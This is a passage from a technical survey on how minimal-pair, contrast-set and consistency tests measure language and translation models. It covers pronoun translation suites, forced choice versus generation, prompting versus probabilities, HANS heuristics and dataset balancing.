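| EuroLLM 9B | 51.4% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
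| Llama 2 13B | 56.7% | 49.6% | 45.9% |
| ALMA 13B | 58.5% | 52.2% | 47.5% |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 59.9% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| Small translation system | 60.4% | 60.4% | 45.3% |

A model that relied on the antecedent should score far lower when the antecedent's gender is changed, because the original pronoun no longer fits. The language models lost only four to seven points. TowerInstruct, a model trained specifically for translation, did almost as well with gibberish as with the real context.

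The small translation system lost 15 points when the earlier sentences contained random tokens but none when the antecedent changed, so it was using something in those sentences other than the antecedent. It may have been copying other pronouns, which the change to the antecedent left untouched.

A similar test for French, with two options per item, produced results that can't reflect pronoun resolution. TowerBase 7B chose correctly 88.1% of the time when it saw the earlier sentences containing the antecedent, and 94.5% of the time when it didn't. TowerInstruct 13B scored 13.8% with the correct context, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

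### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also intervene in a model directly. A Transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the other words in the text. If a head links a German pronoun to its antecedent, changing the strength of that link should change the model's accuracy.

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, examined two small translation systems that scored between 78% and 79% on ContraPro. In one of them, they found an attention head that linked the German pronoun to its German antecedent. Accuracy fell by more than ten points when they almost removed that link, and rose by more than five when they made it as strong as possible.

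This is much better evidence that the system uses the antecedent than a test score is, but it doesn't establish how the system finds the antecedent. A head that linked pronouns to the most prominent noun nearby would look the same whenever that noun was the right one. The system also improved when the researchers strengthened the link between pronoun and antecedent, so some of its errors must have come from that link being too weak.

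Other heads linked the pronoun to related words without affecting accuracy, so a strong link alone does not prove that a model uses it. The most important links were within the German text. ContraPro supplies a correct German translation of the earlier sentences, so a model can often choose the pronoun by matching it to a German noun, without using the English. A system translating a whole document has only its own earlier translations, which may contain mistakes.

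The same team's 2026 study found similar heads in language models. Training a single head of the smaller EuroLLM to strengthen one of these links raised the model's ContraPro accuracy by up to 2.7 points, from 83.1% with one previous sentence as context, and left general translation quality almost unchanged. Weakening or strengthening the strong links in some heads had no significant effect. Maka and colleagues suggest this is because other heads serve the same function.

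### When someone else enters the story

*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) gives further evidence about what happens when there are two candidates, though it tests the choice of German pronouns for people rather than translation. Models were given a text about a person and asked which of four pronouns belonged in a later sentence. In one example, a female vet (*die Tierärztin*) needs coffee because she got up early, and the last sentence begins "The vet said that" and has a gap for the pronoun. *Tierärztin* is a feminine noun, so the last sentence alone is enough to identify the answer as *sie*.

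The models were nearly perfect on *er* and *sie* when the text mentioned only one person. Their accuracy dropped sharply when sentences about a second person, with a different pronoun, came in between. Averaged over all the models and zero to five such sentences, accuracy was 66.5% for *er* and 63.2% for *sie*. People correctly answered all 600 items they were given.

Most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, did this in 72% of its errors with one intervening sentence and 84% with five. Random errors would have used each of the three wrong pronouns about a third of the time. The "it is true" edit suggested something very similar about a much smaller system six years earlier. However, the models Mewes and colleagues tested were not trained to reason before answering, and newer models may do better.

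### Pairs that change the antecedent

DiscEvalMT, an English–French suite from 2018, uses the twin format of Winograd schemas, but the right pronoun changes with the French translation of the antecedent. "It" may refer to a river, translated as *rivière* (feminine) in one item and *fleuve* (masculine) in another.

Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, showed 12 language models both translations of each test item and asked them to pick the right one. GPT-4o scored between 88% and 92% on the final test items with ordinary prompts, and 97% when told to reason step by step. The best earlier systems the researchers list had scored 82% or 83%.

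The step-by-step prompt told the model to find the text in the first sentence that the pronoun referred to, much like the procedure Stojanovski and colleagues had described. Ataee and colleagues report that reasoning helped the stronger models most, though GPT-4's score fell from 94% with the simplest prompt to 88% with the reasoning prompt.

GPT-4o's score of 97% is strong evidence that it can match a pronoun to an antecedent, since no fixed preference for one gender would give that score. But the final test had only 100 items, each shown in both orders, and the items had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The suite also provides little evidence of whether a model can choose between competing antecedents if, as in the river example, there is only one obvious noun.

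Scoring each item separately can still hide a bias. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which gives credit only if a model gets both members of a pair right. Models had to translate English names of professions into Italian with the gender that the context required, and their accuracy was considerably lower on pairs than on single items. Llama 2 and TowerBase, for example, never produced the feminine *la meccanica* for a female mechanic, so they could get half of the items with that word right by using the masculine form, but none of the pairs. The same rule, applied to ContraPro and its synonym edits, would give the 2020 system about 56% instead of 69.8%, if the hand-checked sample is representative.

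### Does skill with pronouns extend to other uses of context?

Translation systems can need earlier sentences to translate more than pronouns. The CTXPRO suite also covers, for example, the choice between formal and informal "you", and sentences like "She will", where the target language may need the missing verb. It has models translate and then checks whether the expected word appears, so its scores are not directly comparable with ContraPro's.

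In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) trained a version of TowerBase 7B on subtitles and tested it with CTXPRO. It produced the right German pronoun in 63.6% of the items. Replacing some of the training data with examples that required context to choose a pronoun raised this by 7.6 points. The same examples added only 0.6 points on formality and 1.0 on missing verbs in German, and only 0.4 to 1.3 points on pronouns in Spanish, French and Russian.

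The model seems to have learned something quite specific to German pronouns. If it had learned more generally to look back for whatever a sentence leaves open, it would probably have improved more elsewhere. A high pronoun score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses context in general.

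## Does choosing the right sentence predict what a model will write?

Choosing the right sentence often doesn't predict what a model will write, because the model is given different text in the two tasks. When it scores a ready-made sentence, the probability of each word depends on earlier words that someone else wrote, but when it writes, each new word depends on the words it has already chosen. Müller and colleagues point out that a translation system being tested is given the human translation as context, even if it would have translated the sentence quite differently.

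A comparison also covers only two or three of the sentences a model could write. In an invented example, a system's most probable translation has a probability of 0.3, while the correct translation in a test item has 0.000001 and the faulty one 0.000002. The system fails the item, but it is 150,000 times as likely to write its most probable translation as the faulty one.

A model can also score well and still often write the wrong word, because forced-choice accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers the right one. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4 scores 100%. If it picks words at random according to those probabilities, it will write the wrong word 40% of the time.

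### Faults that translation systems almost never commit

Vamvas and Sennrich measured how misleading a comparison can be by testing English–German systems for errors they rarely make. German speakers sometimes say *Ding* ("thing") in place of another noun, but this is rare in the systems' training text and very rare in their translations. The researchers replaced a random noun in each human translation with *Ding*. A system that never makes this error should score 100%.

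They tested a second unlikely error, using the genitive after a preposition that needs the dative, as in *seit des Tags* for *seit dem Tag* ("since the day"). People make this error when they try too hard to sound correct. For comparison, the tests also included two errors that translation systems are known to make: dropping the negative prefix *un-*, which turns *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly") into *erwartet* ("expectedly"), and leaving out a clause.

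They built two versions of each test, one from human translations and one from translations by four commercial systems. They then tested large systems with about 270 million parameters and "distilled" systems with about 51 million, which were trained on the large systems' translations. The figures are averages over three systems of each kind.

| Fault | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
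|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive instead of dative | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| *un-* deleted | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Clause left out | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

On the pairs made from human translations, the distilled systems preferred the sentence with *Ding* 5.3% of the time. Taken at face value, this would mean that they sometimes write *Ding* for no reason. With machine translations, the share of these false alarms fell to 1.3%.

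One item shows how this happens. The English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", and the scores are log probabilities per token from a distilled system:

| German for "the committee … on the appointment" | Score |
|---|---|
| The system's own translation: *der Ausschuss … über die Ernennung* | −0.09 |
| Human translation: *das Gremium … über die Personalie* | −3.61 |
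| Human translation with *Ding* | −2.34 |
| Commercial translation, identical to the system's own | −0.09 |
| Commercial translation with *Ding* | −1.25 |

The human translation is good German, but the system assigns its wording such a low probability that *Ding* scores higher than *Personalie*. The system would not write either sentence. When the pair uses wording that the system rates as more probable, the correct sentence scores much higher than the incorrect one.

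Vamvas and Sennrich call the distance between test sentences and a system's own output distributional discrepancy. For $n$ items, with $\hat{Y}_i$ the system's own translation of source $X_i$, and $Y_i^+$ and $Y_i^-$ the correct and faulty translations in the test, the formula is

$$\text{discrepancy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{score}(\hat{Y}_i\mid X_i)-\max\big(\text{score}(Y_i^+\mid X_i),\,\text{score}(Y_i^-\mid X_i)\big)\Big]$$

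In the example, the discrepancy is $-0.09-(-2.34)=2.25$ for the pair from the human translation and zero for the pair from the commercial translation. Across the *Ding* test, the distilled systems' average discrepancy was 2.5 with human text and 0.7 with machine text. The formula is mainly useful for comparing test sets on one system, because different systems' scores may not be on the same scale.

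The result for *un-* matters more in practice, because translation systems do make this error. The distilled systems were almost 16 points worse than the large ones when tested with human translations, but the difference was less than three points with machine translations. A company deciding whether to use the smaller system could easily reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

One objection is that the machine-based tests may be easier. The *un-* test shrank from 408 items to 180, because Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine translation only if it shared the relevant word with the human translation or its faulty copy. The genitive test shrank from 3,404 items to 635, partly because machine translations often avoid the difficult construction. For example, one human translator wrote that Judah lost its land *mitsamt dem Tempel* ("together with the temple"), and a distilled system slightly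 preferred the version with the wrong case after the preposition *mitsamt*. The system's own translation used *und seinen Tempel* ("and its temple"), which avoids the preposition.

Vamvas and Sennrich accept this bias because they want the test to resemble what systems write. The bias can't explain much of the *Ding* result, because the two versions of that test have almost the same number of items (18,647 and 18,659).

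They still recommend human-written pairs for testing how well a system handles unusual text. This matters when a customer requires particular terms, or when a translator types the start of a sentence and the system has to continue it. The edits to ContraPro described earlier test the same kind of robustness. A failure on human-written pairs is therefore evidence that a system has trouble with wording it would not have produced, but only weak evidence that it makes the error in its own translations.

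### Which verbs would the model use?

A test of agreement can get closer to what a model will write by looking at every verb the model might use next. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that the usual tests use a handful of verbs chosen by researchers. They propose two scores based on a much longer list of verbs $\mathcal{L}$. For a sentence beginning $c$ and a verb $\ell$ with correct form $\ell_+$ and wrong form $\ell_-$, these are

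$$\text{EW}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\mathbb{1}\big[P(\ell_+\mid c)>P(\ell_-\mid c)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{MW}=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}P(\ell_+\mid c)}{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\big[P(\ell_+\mid c)+P(\ell_-\mid c)\big]}$$

The equally weighted score (EW) is the share of verbs for which the model gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. The model-weighted score (MW) is the chance that a verb drawn from the model's own probabilities has the right form.

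Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test that uses only the verb "be" would score the model 100%. Its equally weighted score is 50%, because it gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist", and its model-weighted score is 70%.

On BLiMP's agreement templates, GPT-2 scored 91% with the original verbs. When Newman and colleagues tested more than a thousand verbs, it scored 75% with the verbs weighted equally and 82% with them weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Equally weighted scores were lower than the original scores in almost every comparison, so the usual tests overstate how well these models conjugate an arbitrary verb.

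The errors were concentrated among verbs the models were unlikely to produce, where scores fell by up to 40%. Excluding improbable words can therefore make a model's writing more grammatical. BERT is a model that fills in missing words. When it was limited to the most probable words, which together made up 60% of the total probability, its chance of producing a correct verb in one type of relative clause rose from 91% to 97%.

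Testing a model on hand-picked verbs can also make it look worse than its own writing would. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", and so got one of the test's three verbs wrong. But its most probable verbs were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", which are all correct.

The equally weighted score is better evidence that a model has learned a general rule of agreement, while the model-weighted score is better evidence of what the model will write. Even the model-weighted score measures only the model's choice of one word in a sentence that someone else wrote.

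### Choosing the right pronoun but writing the wrong one

Translation systems can also pass a comparison and then make the same error in their own translations. In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) turned ContraPro into a writing test called GenPro. The system translates each passage, and the item is marked correct if the translation contains the expected pronoun and neither of the other two.

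They compared two English–German systems that differed only in the data they had used to learn to translate several sentences together. One learned this from existing translations and from German text that a machine had translated into English. The other learned it only from the machine-translated pairs.

| | Both sources | German originals only |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right pronoun (ContraPro) | 76.5% | 77.9% |
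| Writes the right pronoun (GenPro) | 47.8% | 70.5% |
| Writes it after a human-written beginning | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The two systems score nearly the same on ContraPro but differ by almost 23 points on GenPro. The first row covers all 12,000 items, while the others cover only those whose antecedent is in an earlier sentence, so the meaningful comparison is between columns.

The weaker system overused *es*. On the GenPro items it wrote *es* correctly 94.3% of the time, but *sie* only 29.9% and *er* 20.7%. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that the translations collected from the web include machine translations, which would be a poor source for learning how pronouns depend on earlier sentences.

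In a further experiment, shown in the last row, the researchers supplied the human German translation up to the word before the pronoun, and the difference between the systems disappeared. The weaker system could evidently use the context when it had good German to continue, but often didn't when it had to write all the German itself. Its ContraPro score supports a claim about the first ability, but is little evidence of how well it uses context when translating on its own.

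GenPro can mark a correct pronoun as wrong. If the human translator used *Vorhang* for "curtain" and the system uses *Gardine*, the correct pronoun is *sie*, but GenPro accepts only *er*. Exact matching is a bigger problem when there are many ways to say something. In a similar Russian test of polite and familiar forms of address, the second system's counterpart chose correctly 95.0% of the time but produced the expected phrase only 16.9% of the time. Acceptable translations that use different words may account for much of that gap.

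Accuracy can also miss patterns that appear only over a whole conversation. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) had 45 models choose between "the" and "a" at points where two-year-olds had used one or the other in conversations with their mothers. They measured how often each speaker switched between the two words when repeating a noun the other speaker had just used. Adults talking to each other switched 21.5% of the time and the children 22.6%, but two models trained on 10 million words would have switched about 43% of the time.

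One larger model agreed with the children's choices 89.8% of the time but failed the switching test. Its rate on that test, 24.7%, was only just statistically different from the adults' rate. The evidence that a model can be highly accurate and still show a clearly unnatural pattern is therefore weaker than the study's conclusion suggests.

### Better writing without better test scores

Some small models write much better than you would expect from their minimal-pair scores. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained models on 10 million words each and had them finish sentences such as "I like to play with my". Half the beginnings came from children's speech and half from educational web pages. Another language model judged whether the completed sentences were acceptable.

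| Training text | Child-speech beginnings | Web beginnings | BLiMP | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| Educational web pages | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 91.0% |
| Web sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 52.9% |

The model trained on speech to children wrote far more acceptable sentences than the one trained on web pages, even when both continued text taken from web pages. But it scored only 58.6% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs, while the web-trained model scored 91.0%.

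Sentence length probably explains part of this. The web-trained model typically wrote sentences of 15 to 20 words, which leave many chances for error, while the model trained on speech to children wrote short ones. A model trained only on short web sentences also wrote better and scored worse than the full web model. But it still completed the child-speech beginnings far less well than the model trained on speech to children, so length can't be the whole explanation.

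Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, found a similar mismatch when they changed a model's training. They first trained small models on speech to children, then rewarded them for producing the kinds of sentences that tend to draw particular responses from parents, such as reusing the child's sentence structure or asking what the child meant.

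None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. But rewarding sentences whose structure parents tend to reuse raised the estimated chance that a generated sentence was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points in models trained on one million words and 6.0 points in those trained on ten million. Feedback such as requests for clarification had a smaller positive effect. Rewarding sentences that drew warm responses, or responses with a similar meaning, made the models' writing less grammatical.

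Liu and colleagues also trained a reward on the BLiMP and Zorro pairs themselves, which improved both the test scores and the writing. The result shows rewards can raise the scores, but it is not a fair test of learning because the reward was based on the same material as the test.

A test can require constructions that a model hasn't mastered and can avoid in its own writing. After the successful training, the models' typical sentences included "that is a duck" and "he is a turtle". The analysis accounts for sentence length, but not for every way a model might use simpler grammar. The models may therefore have learned to use familiar structures more often without learning any new ones. Another possibility is that the tests don't cover the errors that the models stopped making.

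In both studies, when a model writes well but scores poorly, its good writing supports only a claim about the kinds of sentence it writes. Researchers could test whether the model avoids a construction by giving it beginnings that require that construction. Hu and colleagues relate this kind of mismatch to a result in learning theory that a learner that sees only examples can generally learn to produce new correct sentences, even if it cannot work out exactly which sentences belong to the language.

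### Asking a model which sentence is right

Researchers can also ask a model directly which sentence is correct. This tests the model's grammar along with its ability to understand the question and report an answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with measuring sentence probabilities on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. For example, they compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and separately asked which was the better English sentence.

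Comparing a model's probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking it. Models with above-chance accuracy also did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, the terms linguists use for what people know about their language and what they do with it.

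Hu and Levy tested models that are now old, and gave them no worked examples or chance to reason. Babarytskyi and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with their 1,444 Ukrainian pairs and 19 newer models. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the labels A and B the second time. Ten models nearly always gave the same letter both times, so they chose the same sentence twice on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

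When shown each pair in both orders, the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters chose the same sentence both times on only 19% of the pairs, yet its prompted accuracy was 84.6%, the third highest in the study. The researchers averaged its preference for the correct sentence over both orders. Suppose a model leans towards the letter A by 5 units and towards the correct sentence by 1. Its preference for the correct sentence is +6 when that sentence is A and −4 when it is B. The average is +1, so the item counts as correct even though the model answered A both times.

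Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that such a score reflects the model's preference for a letter. But a constant preference for one letter cancels out in the average, so the 84.6% is better evidence that the model's probabilities contained information about grammar that did not show up in its answers. The model answered consistently on 19% of pairs, and all of those answers were correct. If it were asked about each pair only once, with the sentences in random order, it would be right on all of those pairs and on half of the rest, or about 60% overall.

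Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, gave consistent answers on more than 60% of the pairs. For three of them, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods. The fourth, a smaller Gemma 3, scored 76.6% by probability and 73.1% when asked. The gap that Hu and Levy found was therefore small or absent in the models that could answer reliably, at least with the one prompt this study used.

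Lapa, a version of Gemma 3 adapted to Ukrainian and trained to follow instructions, fell just below the 60% cutoff and showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98.6% when asked and 88.6% by probability. The gap makes sense for a test of standard usage, because people often write forms that they know the rulebooks reject. The standard Ukrainian for "raise a question" is *porushyty pytannia*, but *pidniaty pytannia* is common even in journalism, and the multilingual models gave the standard version the higher probability only 16% of the time. A model could identify the standard form when asked and still write the common one. Babarytskyi and colleagues did not have the models write their own Ukrainian, so they could not check how often this happens.

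## Can edited versions of a test item expose a shortcut?

Editing a test item can expose a shortcut if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the edited version. The changes to ContraPro exposed a shortcut in one translation system this way. More generally, researchers can write items on which a particular heuristic must fail, or slightly change an existing item so that its correct answer is reversed.

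### Items that defeat a named heuristic

McCoy and colleagues suspected that natural language inference models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. The MultiNLI training data favors this rule, with 2,158 items where it works and only 261 where it fails. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with another simple rule.

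The HANS test set tests for three versions of the heuristic, each a special case of the one before. The table shows how BERT performed on it after training on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis… | Example where it fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
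| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The split between the last two columns shows that it was not guessing on HANS, even though its average of about 55% is close to chance for two labels. A model that simply couldn't handle the sentences would do badly on both halves. Crowd workers found HANS fairly hard, but their scores on the two halves were similar, at 75% on the entailments and 77% on the rest. Three linguists averaged 97%.

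BERT got none of the items with a swapped subject and object right, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". But earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject–verb agreement, so it probably had some information about which noun was the subject. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had not learned from MultiNLI how to use that information for inference. If so, a high score on a grammar suite is weak evidence that a model will use the same grammar in another task.

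McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. To check whether it had only memorized the templates, they repeated the training without some of the sentence types, with mixed results. BERT had originally recognized that passives like "The authors were supported by the tourists" entail active sentences like "The tourists supported the authors". After training in which the only passives had the opposite label, it got all of these wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

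Li and colleagues used a program to edit test items by rule, and these edits carry the same risk. RoBERTa got 93% of one group of MultiNLI items right, but only 5% of the versions with a future-tense premise and a past-tense hypothesis, which the program always labels neutral. Training on edited items raised its score on those versions to 99%. But experts disagreed with many of the program's labels, so RoBERTa had probably learned the program's rule rather than when two sentences contradict each other.

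### Small edits that change the answer

HANS can detect only heuristics that somebody has already thought of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a method that doesn't require a list of heuristics. Someone who knows a dataset well takes an item from its test set and edits it slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most of the surface cues survive the edit, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

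In one item, a passage describes Tom as an alcoholic, and the model has to judge whether he is likely to drink every other night. The edited passage says he has very healthy habits. Another item tests whether a parser can tell which word a phrase belongs to. The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it describes the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency".

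The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. These are six of the ten:

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
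| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| English parsing | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

(The first two DROP figures are scores that give partial credit.)

The edits may also have made some items harder. To check, the researchers who had not written the edits answered items from four datasets. They did about equally well on original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%). On Quoref, a reading test, their score fell 6.8 points on the edited items while the model's fell 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's drop.

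They did not run this check on DROP, where scores fell the most, and some of the DROP edits deliberately added reasoning steps. But the model scored 67.5 on those edits and only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the paragraph does. The low score after reordering is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall in scores is.

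Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that the model gets something wrong near that item, but passing shows only that the model handles the few edits someone wrote.

### Scoring whole groups

The last column of the table is consistency, the share of groups in which the model answers every version correctly. For a collection $G$ of groups, it is

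$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \prod_{i\in g}\mathbb{1}[\text{answer to item } i \text{ is correct}]$$

The product is 1 only if every answer in the group is right, so consistency is much stricter than accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four versions of an item right only $0.9^4 \approx 65.6\%$ of the time.

A consistency score is therefore better evidence of a shortcut when it is lower than unrelated errors would produce. A low score alone may not indicate one. The parsing data has one edit per sentence, so unrelated errors would give a consistency of about $0.647\times0.460=29.8\%$. The actual figure was 17.3%, so the parser's successes on one version often came with failures on the other. Gardner and colleagues suggest that it attached "with" to the same word, either "demanded" or "talks", mostly regardless of what followed.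 For the film reviews, the same calculation gives 79.0%, close to the actual 77.8%.

### Winograd pairs

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of scoring to Winograd schemas, which already come in pairs of nearly identical sentences. For example, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" is paired with a version that ends in "small". Earlier studies had scored the two sentences separately. Guessing gets 50% of single sentences right, but it gets both sentences right in only 25% of pairs.

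Under group scoring, a version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, a large collection of such sentences, fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original Winograd test and from 71.5% to 58.5% on WinoGrande. If its errors had been unrelated to one another, the scores would have fallen to 80.5% and 51.1%. The drops therefore give little reason to think that this model was ignoring the word that changes.

Models with no training on the task gave different results. Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had the model choose the final word, for example "large" or "small" after "because the trophy is too". On WinoGrande, ALBERT, the best model, scored 58.7% on single sentences but 20.8% on pairs, slightly below chance.

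ALBERT seems to have preferred one of the two words in each pair, and the rest of the sentence rarely changed its choice. Elazar and colleagues describe this performance as random, but the two scores together imply that ALBERT got exactly one twin right in $2\times(58.7-20.8)\approx76\%$ of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Since both twins offer the same two words, getting only one right means choosing the same word both times.

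ALBERT did much better on the original Winograd test, getting 57.6% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues give this result less weight because that test contains clues. When they deleted both nouns from the sentences, leaving texts like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the trained RoBERTa still got 40.4% of the pairs right, compared with 31.1% on WinoGrande. But untrained models could also have done so badly on WinoGrande because some of its sentences are very unnatural, such as one about buying "a steel property" and a "wooden property".

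Group scoring can't detect a shortcut that works on both versions of an item, as word association sometimes does. In one Winograd sentence, a man with broken ankles is walking with crutches, and "they" should soon be "unnecessary". That word suits crutches much better than ankles. The other version may contain a similar clue.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models have improved greatly since these studies, but consistency scores still reveal weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

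The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Weaker models scored far lower, including one comparatively small, fast model that scored 18.6%.

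The 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because the selection favored questions that models tend to get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person.

The fall from about 97% to 86% doesn't need a shortcut to explain it either. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The five best models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so their failures look more like unreliability than a fixed wrong rule.

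Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This could be because the models use a shortcut when reading images or because they don't see the details well enough.

### Telling unreliability from a shortcut

Two models can have the same consistency for different reasons. Suppose each item has four versions, and a certain shortcut gives the right answer on two of them. The numbers are invented, and errors on different versions are unrelated:

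| | Shortcut works (two versions) | Shortcut fails (two versions) | Average accuracy | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 90% each | 90% each | 90% | 65.6% |
| Model that sometimes uses the shortcut | 100% each | 81% each | 90.5% | 65.6% |

The difference between the models appears when we score the versions where the shortcut gives the right answer separately from those where it doesn't, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. In the last two columns alone, the models look practically the same.

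Repeating a question also helps, because a model that follows a fixed rule should make the same mistake each time. But one set of answers is not enough. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), 15 models answered 2,365 school science questions in 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Even accurate models could be unstable. A question's difficulty in one set-up was a poor guide to its difficulty for the model in general, with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging all 32 set-ups raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

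If a model fails on an edited item, a researcher should ask the question in several other ways before concluding that the model relies on a shortcut. Even if the failure persists, the edited version may just be harder for the model. The case for a shortcut is strongest when the researcher can predict which versions the model will get wrong and what it will answer.

### Should any single word predict the answer?

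One remedy for telltale words is to make them equally common with every answer, as Gururangan and colleagues suggested. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, a largely different team with the same lead author as the contrast sets, argue that this should hold for every word in a test of language understanding. For a word $x_i$ and a set of possible answers $Y$, they want

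$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{|Y|}$$

The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically. A model that relies on the word has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how to understand a given one.

They also show how a small bias in data collection creates such a cue. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person choosing examples discards a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain it. For every positive example with the word, $1-r$ negative ones remain, so a review containing it is positive with probability $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds if $r$ is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the bias easier to detect statistically but doesn't remove it.

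Edits can remove cues like this, but Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, only about half of the edits should change the answer. If every edit reverses the answer, the new text can contain new cues. In the BoolQ contrast sets, about 43% of the edits changed the answer for the typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In the IMDb sets, every edit reversed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. For example, one edit turned "promising" into "perfect" and "copious" into "hilarious". The drop on IMDb may be modest partly because a model can get many edited reviews right from the new words alone.

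Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing individual words leaves some shortcuts in place, while balancing every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the words are balanced. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would prevent this but leave longer phrases as cues. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each text is equally likely to have either label.

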